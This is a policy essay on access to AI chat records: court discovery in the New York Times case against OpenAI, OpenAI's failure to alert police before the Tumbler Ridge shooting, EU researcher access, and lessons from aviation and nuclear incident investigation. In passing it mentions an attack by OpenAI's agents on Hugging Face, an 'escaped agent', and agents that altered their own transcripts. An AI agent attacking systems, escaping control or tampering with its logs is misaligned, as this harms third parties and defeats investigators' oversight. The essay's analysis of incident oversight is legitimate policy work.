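Agents wrote most of the Hugging Face transcripts, so OpenAI protected them mainly as trade secrets. But people write half the messages in a conversation with ChatGPT, and some of those messages are about their illnesses, debts or marriages.

Courts, police and university researchers want to read some of the conversations people have with AI systems, but litigants have received by far the most. A newspaper suing OpenAI has obtained 20 million of them. European law does not yet require OpenAI to show researchers any.

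### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York is handling them together. The publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT repeats their articles to its users, so in May 2024 they asked for chats related to their content.

OpenAI replied that it could not easily find every chat that mentioned the Times. It compresses old chats before storing them and leaves only a few details, such as the date, searchable. To search the text, it would have to decompress billions of chats.

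Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting other chats, some of them at users' request. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge overseeing the exchange of evidence, refused to make the company keep everything. But she asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete, and by May it still had not said whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to keep all the output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

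A copyright dispute had therefore stopped people who had nothing to do with it from permanently deleting their chats. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), though the Times still wanted the company to keep some data from April to September.

### Why the judges ordered all 20 million

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats, then asked the court for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. They picked these from a list of dates and similar details. OpenAI began to unpack the chats and remove names, contact details and identifying numbers. In October 2025 the company offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work, but the publishers wanted all 20 million.

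In a November filing, OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT copied articles. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI offered classifier labels, which would show what people use ChatGPT for without revealing what they wrote.

In December, OpenAI (2025) added that a chat about someone's finances or immigration status is still private after the name is removed. It also accused the court of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models. The Times had a special reason to withhold them, since journalists can claim a legal privilege to protect their reporting. But OpenAI was right that its users had no lawyer in the case and no chance to object.

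Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample in November, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains their reasoning. Chats that reproduce articles are relevant to the publishers' claims, and chats that don't may help OpenAI's defence of "fair use", the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Wang thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the sample's small size relative to the tens of billions of chats OpenAI keeps, the removal of identifying details, and a court order that restricts what the publishers can do with the evidence.

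Stein added that no legal authority required the court to choose the least intrusive method. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but he considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company had kept them lawfully. The distinction is legally fair, but few people who tell ChatGPT about a divorce expect a newspaper's lawyers to have access to the conversation.

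Wang also cited a case in which music publishers had obtained five million chats from Anthropic. OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic had offered those chats, so that court never had to weigh the privacy of Anthropic's users.

The publishers had a good reason to refuse OpenAI's offer to run the searches itself. The National Law Review points out that whoever runs a search controls what the other side can find. METR and Redwood later had the same problem at OpenAI.

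OpenAI complied with the order. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant.

### What the publishers' experts found

OpenAI now relies on the records it fought to withhold. In September 2026 it asked Stein to decide the case without a trial. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found only 24 chats in the 20 million that repeated the publishers' articles word for word. The Times's experts found almost the same rate. The longest passages the memorandum mentions were 29 and 43 words.

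A figure like 24 means little unless you know how many chats the expert searched, so Wang was right that the apparently irrelevant chats would matter. The lowest of the other experts' rates, for The Intercept, would be less than half a chat in 20 million, so the experts must have been counting different things, which is another reason both sides need the text.

Microsoft, which the Times is also suing, handed over 8.2 million chats with its Copilot assistant. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that 59,545 of them, or about one in 138, shared at least 16 words with news content that Copilot had drawn on. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because Microsoft's sample included only chats that mentioned the publishers' websites, and 16 words in common is a low threshold. But people who saw only one of the figures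 would form very different ideas of how often chatbots copy the news, depending on which one they saw.

The publishers have since asked for more chats. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, from before it had a filter to block the repetition of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If ChatGPT ever copied articles often, it presumably did so before the filter was added.

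In July the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting chats and of hiding, for two years, tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their work, and asked the court to punish it (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If the accusation is true, OpenAI's original reason for not producing the chats was misleading. As of 2 November, Stein had not yet ruled on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

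### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automatic review flagged conversations about gun violence. The Canadian Press article *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that some employees had considered alerting the police. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting.

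OpenAI's rule was to tell police about a user who posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It considered alerting Canadian police about a user who later became the suspect in a school shooting, but said it had seen no credible or imminent planning (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect*, 2026). The attack came about eight months later, so OpenAI was literally correct about the timing. But a rule that requires imminence will miss most early warnings, which give police the most time to act.

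After the ban, Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police named her, according to CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026). OpenAI's Ann O'Leary disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She also listed "immediate steps" the company was taking and said it would have told police about the account if those steps had been in place earlier. Sam Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted police, DW reported.

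British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call might have saved eight lives, depending on what the messages contained, what police already knew about the user, and whether they would have had grounds to intervene.

Canadian law gave OpenAI little guidance. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argued that Parliament had failed to set out what AI companies must do when they detect dangerous behaviour. In late September, British Columbia was still asking the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

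Even a regulator with legal powers has struggled to see the records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. The company is contesting the order, as The Canadian Press reported on 30 October in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

### Should companies have to tell the police?

The case for a duty to report is that reporting takes little effort once a company has found a conversation alarming enough to ban the user, and it may save lives. Some professionals already have a similar duty. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

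But a therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI's software screens a huge number of strangers. Very few of them are planning a murder, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who aren't. The table illustrates this using invented error rates and OpenAI's figure of a billion weekly users.

| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Users in a week | OpenAI's figure, rounded | 1 billion |
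| Users planning to kill someone | One in a million | 1,000 |
| Planners the software flags | 90% | 900 |
| Other users it flags by mistake | One in 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| Mistakes left after staff read the chats | One in 100 | About 1,000 |

In this example, company staff would read about 101,000 people's private conversations, and more than half of their reports to police would be wrong, even if they never dismissed a real threat. The mistaken reports might be about a crime novelist, a teenager making a tasteless joke, or someone describing violent thoughts that frighten them. Sending armed police to that last person's home could endanger them. Others in the same position may stop confiding in a chatbot, or switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company staff would read their conversations.

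Three months before the shooting, OpenAI was promising its users more privacy. In a blog post on the Times case, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as plans to harm others, might ever reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". OpenAI could keep that promise under a duty to report threats to life. Keeping it would be much harder if the law punished companies for every threat they missed, because they would then hire many more readers and report anything doubtful.

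A narrow duty to report conversations to the police seems justified. It would apply once a trained employee had read a conversation and concluded that someone's life was in serious danger, whether or not an attack seemed imminent. The law should protect employees who make an honest mistake, whether they report a harmless conversation or fail to report a dangerous one. Companies should publish how many reports they make, and police should publish how many were useful, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the threshold for reporting is right.

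The duty should also let the company choose the conversations. Police who suspect a particular person can seek a court order for that person's chats. A right to search everyone's chats would turn a safety measure into mass surveillance, and a government could easily extend the search terms from murder to protest.

### Article 40: a right for researchers

University researchers usually want to know about groups of people, such as how often chatbots encourage users' delusions. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them a legal way to get internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before the Act, they depended on the companies' voluntary programmes, as Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

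To get internal data, a researcher must become a "vetted researcher". Applicants must belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) list these last three conditions for public data too. The data must be necessary for studying a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children, so a study of whether agents deceive their developers might not qualify.

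The regulator in the country where a company has its European base decides whether researchers get access. Researchers can apply to that regulator or to the one in their own country, which passes the application on. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides for many of the largest companies and can end a researcher's access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to a guide on Mondaq.

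A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It then has to propose an alternative. With chatbots, the lack of data may matter a great deal, because a company can't show researchers chats it has deleted. Companies also publish catalogues of their data, but the European Commission's detailed rules let researchers request data that the catalogues leave out.

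The process opened in October 2025. By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but none had obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). That month, the Commission and national regulators met the companies to help advance the first requests (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). Seven months without data is slow even for a new procedure, and a chatbot may have changed completely by the time a study of it begins.

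None of those requests could have forced OpenAI to open ChatGPT's records, because the Commission did not designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine until 31 August 2026. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, or by the end of December, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator will probably decide on requests.

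It is unclear how much of ChatGPT will be open to researchers. Someone who asks it for today's election results is plainly using it as a search engine, but that may not be true of someone who talks to it all night about feeling lonely, though a psychologist would probably be more interested in that conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission has supervised the service for some months. ChatGPT's DSA designation also doesn't cover other companies' chatbots, such as Claude.

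### What researchers use in the meantime

Some researchers have collected chats themselves. For WildChat, released in 2024, Zhao and colleagues gathered a million conversations by offering people free use of ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect and publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from 2023, has a million conversations with 25 models, mostly from a website where visitors compared chatbots. Other researchers can read the chats in both collections in full and check one another's counts.

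But people who know that strangers may read their messages are likely to hold some things back, and a free research website attracts more programmers and hobbyists than an ordinary app. The models are also long out of date. Consent doesn't solve every privacy problem. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah and colleagues found that WildChat's users had disclosed personal details even in requests for translation or code, where a privacy filter might not look for them.

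Donated chats come closer to ordinary use. A ChatGPT user can download their whole history and give it to a research team, which can then follow one person over many months. This is the best way to study how a delusion develops, but a poor way to find out how common delusions are, because donors volunteer and can delete whatever embarrasses them. The chats also include details about donors' friends and relatives, who never agreed to take part.

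The companies have far more data, and they publish summaries of some of what they learn from it. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues described Clio, Anthropic's method for doing this. A model records the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations together. A model then writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details. Clio drops groups that are too small, and a final check looks for anything that might identify a person. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

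OpenAI took a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues. Classifiers labelled a large sample of messages so the researchers could count topics without reading anyone's chats. These counts are good evidence on whether people use ChatGPT more for writing or programming, and collecting them intrudes much less on users' privacy than handing over 20 million chats.

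Summaries are much weaker evidence about harm than full conversations. The rule that drops small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it also removes rare events. Twenty-four copied articles in 20 million chats would probably be missing from a summary, and so would one teenager's conversations about a shooting. A label such as "emotional support" doesn't show whether the chatbot calmed the user or made things worse, because that depends on the order of the messages. Readers can learn how often the classifier mislabelled chats only from tests that the company chose to run.

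The company also chooses which questions to ask. Anthropic can publish the share of its users who seek relationship advice without ever counting how many became dependent on Claude. Outsiders can't do that count themselves, or rerun the published analysis to see whether a different definition would change the answer, as it did with Copilot's 16-word matches.

Companies could fix much of this without releasing more private text. They could let outside researchers write the classifiers' questions and run them inside the company or in a secure enclave. To measure the errors, the researchers would read a few thousand chats from consenting users and compare their own labels with the classifier's. This would give an independent estimate of the error rate, though only an approximate one, because consenting users may differ from everyone else.

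## How does aviation get its recordings read?

A microphone records everything airline pilots say in the cockpit, and their unions have long worried about who might listen. American law mostly limits access to crash investigators, who may not release the audio.

Other aviation records have different readers and rules. Airlines study data from ordinary flights, NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, and a shared programme combines data from many airlines. Crash investigators read their evidence thoroughly, but people did much less with the routine records before January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Those records had shown close approaches at the same airport for years.

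### After a crash

An airliner carries two recorders built to survive a crash. One of them, the flight data recorder, stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. For airliners built since August 2002, American rules list 88 kinds of measurement and set how accurately and how often the recorder must take each one. The recorder holds at least the last 25 hours. An investigator therefore knows what should be on it before anyone opens it, whereas Europe's AI Act doesn't specify what most AI logs must contain.

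Cockpit voice recorders store the crew's speech, radio calls and background noise, but many hold only the last two hours. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet soon after take-off. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched the voice recorder off in time, and it recorded over the whole emergency. Later that year Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders. AI companies' 30-day retention periods are much longer, but investigators can still lose evidence if nobody saves the records in time.

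The airline must preserve the recorders and the wreckage until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes charge of them. Specialists at the NTSB's laboratory in Washington then extract the data. NTSB investigators can enter the crash site, inspect related records and subpoena documents and witnesses, and a federal court can enforce the subpoenas. METR and Redwood had none of these powers at OpenAI.

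The NTSB still needs the companies' help, because few people outside Boeing, for example, understand a new Boeing aircraft in detail. It lets the airline, the manufacturer and the unions join an investigation as "parties", whose experts explain how the equipment works. Lawyers and insurers may not take part, and the NTSB's own staff write the analysis. Party representatives can also join the small group that listens to the cockpit recording and prepares a transcript. Party status gives companies an early look at the evidence and some chance to influence the findings. An AI investigator would depend on developers' engineers in much the same way.

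The NTSB can publish the parts of the cockpit transcript relevant to the accident, usually when it releases its other factual records. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, cannot use the recording to fine pilots or suspend their licences. A judge may let the two sides in a lawsuit hear the recording under a confidentiality order, but they cannot use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages.

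Most countries follow a similar principle. Under Annex 13 to the main international treaty on civil aviation, the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". Courts can still assign blame separately. Annex 13 also requires investigators to be independent of the regulator and sets which country leads, normally the one where the crash happened. AI has no rule for who leads an investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, California, Alabama, the FTC and the European Commission began separate inquiries.

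The NTSB's job is to determine the probable causes of accidents and recommend ways to prevent more, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must reply to them within 90 days but can refuse them. Because the NTSB has no regulatory role, it never has to judge its own rules and can blame the regulator when the regulator is at fault.

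The 2025 collision shows what careful reading of recordings can add. About two minutes before the crash, a controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to land on a different runway. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the word is missing from the helicopter's recording. Shortly before the crash, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". From the tower's side of the conversation alone, the crew would have seemed to ignore an instruction they had probably never heard.

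### Records of ordinary flights

Crashes are too rare to reveal most hazards, so people in aviation also study flights that land safely. The United States has three main channels for this.

| Channel | Who reads | Scale | What they remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA): data from aircraft recorders | Each airline's own analysts | Most flights by an airline's equipped aircraft | The crew's identity |
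| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS): accounts by pilots, controllers and others | Aviation experts working for NASA | About 100,000 reports a year | Names and identifying details |
| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS): pooled data and reports | MITRE, a non-profit research organisation | More than 250 participants in 2024, including 45 airlines | The airline's identity too |

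FOQA software compares each flight with set limits and flags events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. An analyst checks whether each flagged event really happened and looks for patterns over many flights. Typically only a "gatekeeper", often from the pilots' union, can find out who was flying and ask them what happened. The FAA may not use the data to punish pilots or airlines, except for crimes and deliberate acts. In 1997 Congress's auditors described an airline whose pilots exceeded the limits more often when flying visually than on instruments. The airline reconsidered how to divide its training between the two.

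ASRS began after one airline's warning failed to reach another airline's pilots. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misread an approach to a Washington airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA and NASA set up ASRS in 1976, with NASA in charge so that people could report mistakes without telling the FAA, which might punish them.

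At least two experts read each ASRS report, and they alert the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer to urgent problems. The fixes prompted by reports are usually modest, such as a clearer airport sign or a corrected chart. Each reporter gets a dated receipt. If the FAA later finds that the reporter unintentionally broke a rule, the receipt generally prevents a fine or suspension, provided the report was filed within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Anyone can search the anonymised reports online.

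A single airline may have too few near misses to notice a pattern, so ASIAS combines flight data and reports from many airlines with radar and weather records. After an early study of ground-proximity warnings in the San Francisco Bay area, the FAA changed some of the routes there.

Airlines share this data on strict conditions. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a 2012 agreement lets the NTSB ask ASIAS only about specific airline accidents. ASIAS's board has to approve each request, and the NTSB can't publish what it receives without the board's permission. The NTSB therefore can't browse the pooled data to prevent a crash, although it can subpoena evidence after one.

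Warren Randolph, the NTSB's acting head of aviation safety, still thinks protection is essential. He said in AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) that organisations needed to know that sharing data would not lead to enforcement action. He also said the NTSB uses a language model to help transcribe recordings, and that its scientists are responsible for validating the result. Such validation is feasible for two hours of cockpit audio, but not for the Hugging Face transcripts.

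### The warnings at Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 the Black Hawk helicopter hit a passenger jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac river that passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter over the eastern bank at the permitted 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path. The gap was even smaller further out over the river.

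The NTSB found signs of the danger in several sets of records, which different organisations held.

| Record | Period | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data, analysed by ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | The FAA and ASIAS |
| The same data | The same | 85 of those, within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | The FAA and ASIAS |
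| FAA flight-path data for two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 within 500 feet | The FAA's air traffic organisation |
| Airlines' FOQA data | 2021 to 2024 | 78 automatic commands to avoid a helicopter | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Pilots' reports through their airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | The FAA and ASIAS |
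| ASRS reports | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Anyone |

The 15,214 cases, about 13 a day, make the airport sound more dangerous than it was. Controllers at Reagan routinely let helicopters fly close to aeroplanes if the pilots could see each other, and the radar data doesn't show whether they could. The 85 closest cases are more alarming.

The written reports were also easy to miss for anyone who didn't already know that helicopters were the problem. Pilots filed 16,116 reports about the airport through their airlines in that period, and only about one in 190 concerned a close call with a helicopter. Among the controllers' mandatory reports, about one in 1,900 did.

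### Why nobody acted

The FAA had access to most of these records, but one of the main measures of collision risk didn't work at the low altitudes where the danger was greatest. An airliner's collision-avoidance system can command its pilots to climb or descend, and ASIAS tracked those commands. The system doesn't issue them below about 900 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Reagan looked safer than average by this measure, with 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationally. The system does give milder warnings at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport weren't set up to save them for FOQA.

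Another FAA program scored encounters between aircraft by risk and sent the riskiest to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it produced 874 reports for the area around Reagan. Homendy explained that the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they didn't class any of the 874 as a near midair collision. As with the food-ordering company's AI grader, software flagged a problem that was then disregarded, either by people or under the rules.

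Most helicopter operators didn't know they were setting off alarms in airliners, because the FAA had no established process for telling them. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The change was easy to make, and it suggests that sharing the data would have removed some of the danger.

The Army might have spotted the problem itself, but it didn't collect flight data from its helicopters for safety analysis. Military policy required this, but an Army official testified that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had declined to pay for it. Until shortly before the crash, the brigade that flew the helicopter had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the previous year.

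The Air Current calls the crash "the predictable outcome of a deteriorating system", and the tower's own controllers had recognised the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the later crash site in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and they repeated the proposal in later years. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its chart rules reserved "hotspots" for hazards on the ground.

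The people best placed to judge the risk had recognised it and suggested a remedy but had no power to adopt it, which makes the failure worse than a lack of data or readers. FlightGlobal quoted Homendy in March 2025 as calling the FAA's inaction "stronger than an oversight". The NTSB later named the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the accident's probable cause, along with its placement of the route and its failure to review the data.

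Some FAA staff feared retaliation despite the protections for reporting, and one air traffic safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. The FAA also repeatedly failed to give the NTSB information it had requested, sometimes after agreeing to do so.

### What changed

The NTSB recommended changes before it published its final report. On 11 March 2025, six weeks after the collision, it asked the FAA to stop helicopters using that part of Route 4 when aircraft were landing on the runway involved. The FAA took the segment off its charts three days later, and by January 2026 it had decided to remove the whole route.

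Some of the final report's 50 recommendations deal directly with the failure to use the records. The NTSB wants the FAA to define a "close proximity encounter" objectively, keep a public database of these encounters, and tell everyone involved in a near miss about it while the data still exists. It wants the Army to start analysing its helicopters' flight data.

Other changes have taken longer. The NTSB has for years wanted more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions and can warn pilots of traffic. In November 2024, two months before the crash, the FAA told the NTSB that it would not pursue further requirements for now. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that members of the House and Senate agreed in November 2026 to make the equipment compulsory, but were still negotiating over military aircraft.

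### Should AI have its own accident investigator?

In September 2026, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reported that two experts, Arnold and Llerena, wanted a federal AI investigator modelled on the NTSB, with power to compel documents and testimony. Ten days later, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommended independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. It also recommended that reporting rules cover training, testing and internal use, and such rules would apply to the Hugging Face attack. METR had proposed something similar in July.

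Members of both parties in Congress have since proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Biden administration set up an earlier board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. It had no subpoena power and some of its members came from technology companies, but it still published a severe report on Microsoft's security in 2024. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies. A board created by statute would be harder to shut down, and Congress could give it the power to demand transcripts.

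An investigator would also need usable records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. A standard for agents could be as specific as the rules for flight recorders. It might require a log that records the model's version and every instruction and tool call, with times, and a copy of that log that the agent can't alter.

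Researchers disagree about how much power the investigator should have. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites the NTSB's access to flight logs and staff as a precedent, but proposes that a government agency should also be able to make AI companies adopt its recommendations. The FAA's refusals before the Washington collision are a good argument for this. However, engineers would probably be less frank with an agency that could order expensive changes, and the agency might later have to investigate a failure of its own orders. It seems better to keep investigation separate from regulation and make the regulator answer each recommendation publicly by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal.

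Aviation's protection for people who report problems is harder to copy. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes Chatzipanagiotis's argument that Europe should separate AI incident reporting from liability, as aviation does, and create independent investigators. GovAI wants to try "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early, candid reports. But ASRS protects a pilot who admits an honest mistake, and it doesn't stop passengers from suing the airline. A developer that reports an escaped agent may have risked harm to other people's computers to release a product sooner. The protection should therefore cover engineers who speak up, and perhaps reduce the penalty for a company that reports promptly, but leave victims free to sue.

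Some researchers doubt that AI can follow aviation's example closely. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack aviation's investigators. One database includes both a patrol robot that drove away homeless people and a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders, and a fix for one would be useless for the other. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. The FAA's experience at Reagan National Airport showed the same thing. These objections are weaker for an investigator that deals only with the most advanced agents, because a few developers build most of these agents and the agents' failures have a lot in common.

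Full investigations are also slow compared with AI development. The NTSB took a year to finish its report on the collision, and a developer may replace its best model several times in a year. But the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in six weeks, about as long as METR and Redwood took to publish their findings after Hugging Face cut off the attack.

Other differences will be harder to overcome. A plane crash is obvious, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible. Pilots can't rewrite their flight data, whereas agents had altered parts of some of the transcripts. Aviation investigators can measure how close two aircraft came, although the FAA had no agreed threshold for "too close". Nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI agent came to causing serious harm. An AI board would have to define near misses before it could count them,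 and developers would have a strong interest in keeping the definition narrow.

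## How does nuclear power get its operating records read?

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing a second valve. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake with the reactor near full power, and the core partly melted.

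Before the Three Mile Island accident, as at Reagan airport, people had recognised the danger and written it down. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, put its own inspectors at every plant and tightened its reporting rules. The industry set up its own confidential review body. A separate system of seals and cameras checks that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

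### Who knew about the valve

The valve sits on top of a tank that keeps the reactor's water under pressure. Operators watched the water level in this tank to judge whether the whole system was full. But when the valve is stuck open, the level can rise while the reactor loses water. At Three Mile Island the operators thought the system was overfilling, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, though it seemed to show that the valve had closed.

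President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. Its report, *The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979), and its detailed findings trace several warnings that never reached the operators. Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) had supplied both reactors.

| When | Who knew | Where the warning stopped |
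|---|---|---|
| From September 1977 | B&W and the NRC, which both investigated the Davis-Besse incident | Neither told other plants what the operators should have done |
| January 1978 | An NRC official who saw that operators were likely to make this mistake | The NRC didn't notify the plants |
| February 1978 | A senior B&W engineer who urged the company to send out clear instructions | B&W sent none |
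| April 1978 | An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, who sent B&W his analysis of the misleading water level | B&W took nine months to reply and didn't tell its customers |
| Before March 1979 | B&W, at whose plants such valves had stuck open nine times | B&W didn't tell its customers |

The B&W engineer warned clearly in his memo that if the Davis-Besse incident had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. B&W's customer service staff worried that his instructions might overfill the system and asked another department about it. Nobody had settled the question when the accident happened, 13 months after the memo. The President's Commission concluded that the warning "fell between the cracks".

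A warning might also have been delayed at Three Mile Island. The staff who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background, and their summaries could take months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. The commission called the general problem a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety issues and sometimes studied them, but nobody made sure they were resolved.

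The plant's own records were poor too. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that listed them fell more than an hour behind and then jammed, losing some of the data. Investigators got much better data from a recorder that B&W had installed temporarily when the plant started up and had never removed. The President's Commission noted that the NRC didn't require plants to have such a recorder.

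Little radiation escaped, and the commission expected at most a few extra cancer deaths and quite possibly none. It estimated the cost at $1 billion or more.

### Inspectors with a desk at the plant

The NRC began stationing inspectors at plants shortly before the accident and later extended the practice to every plant. Each site now has at least two inspectors. They walk around the plant, watch the operators and read the plant's internal problem reports, which can number in the thousands each year.

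The federal rule in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections* requires the company to open its records and buildings to inspectors. It gives them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's, once they have shown identification and passed the usual security and radiation checks. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The company must also provide an office that gives the inspector "both visual and acoustic privacy", according to the NRC's text of the rule.

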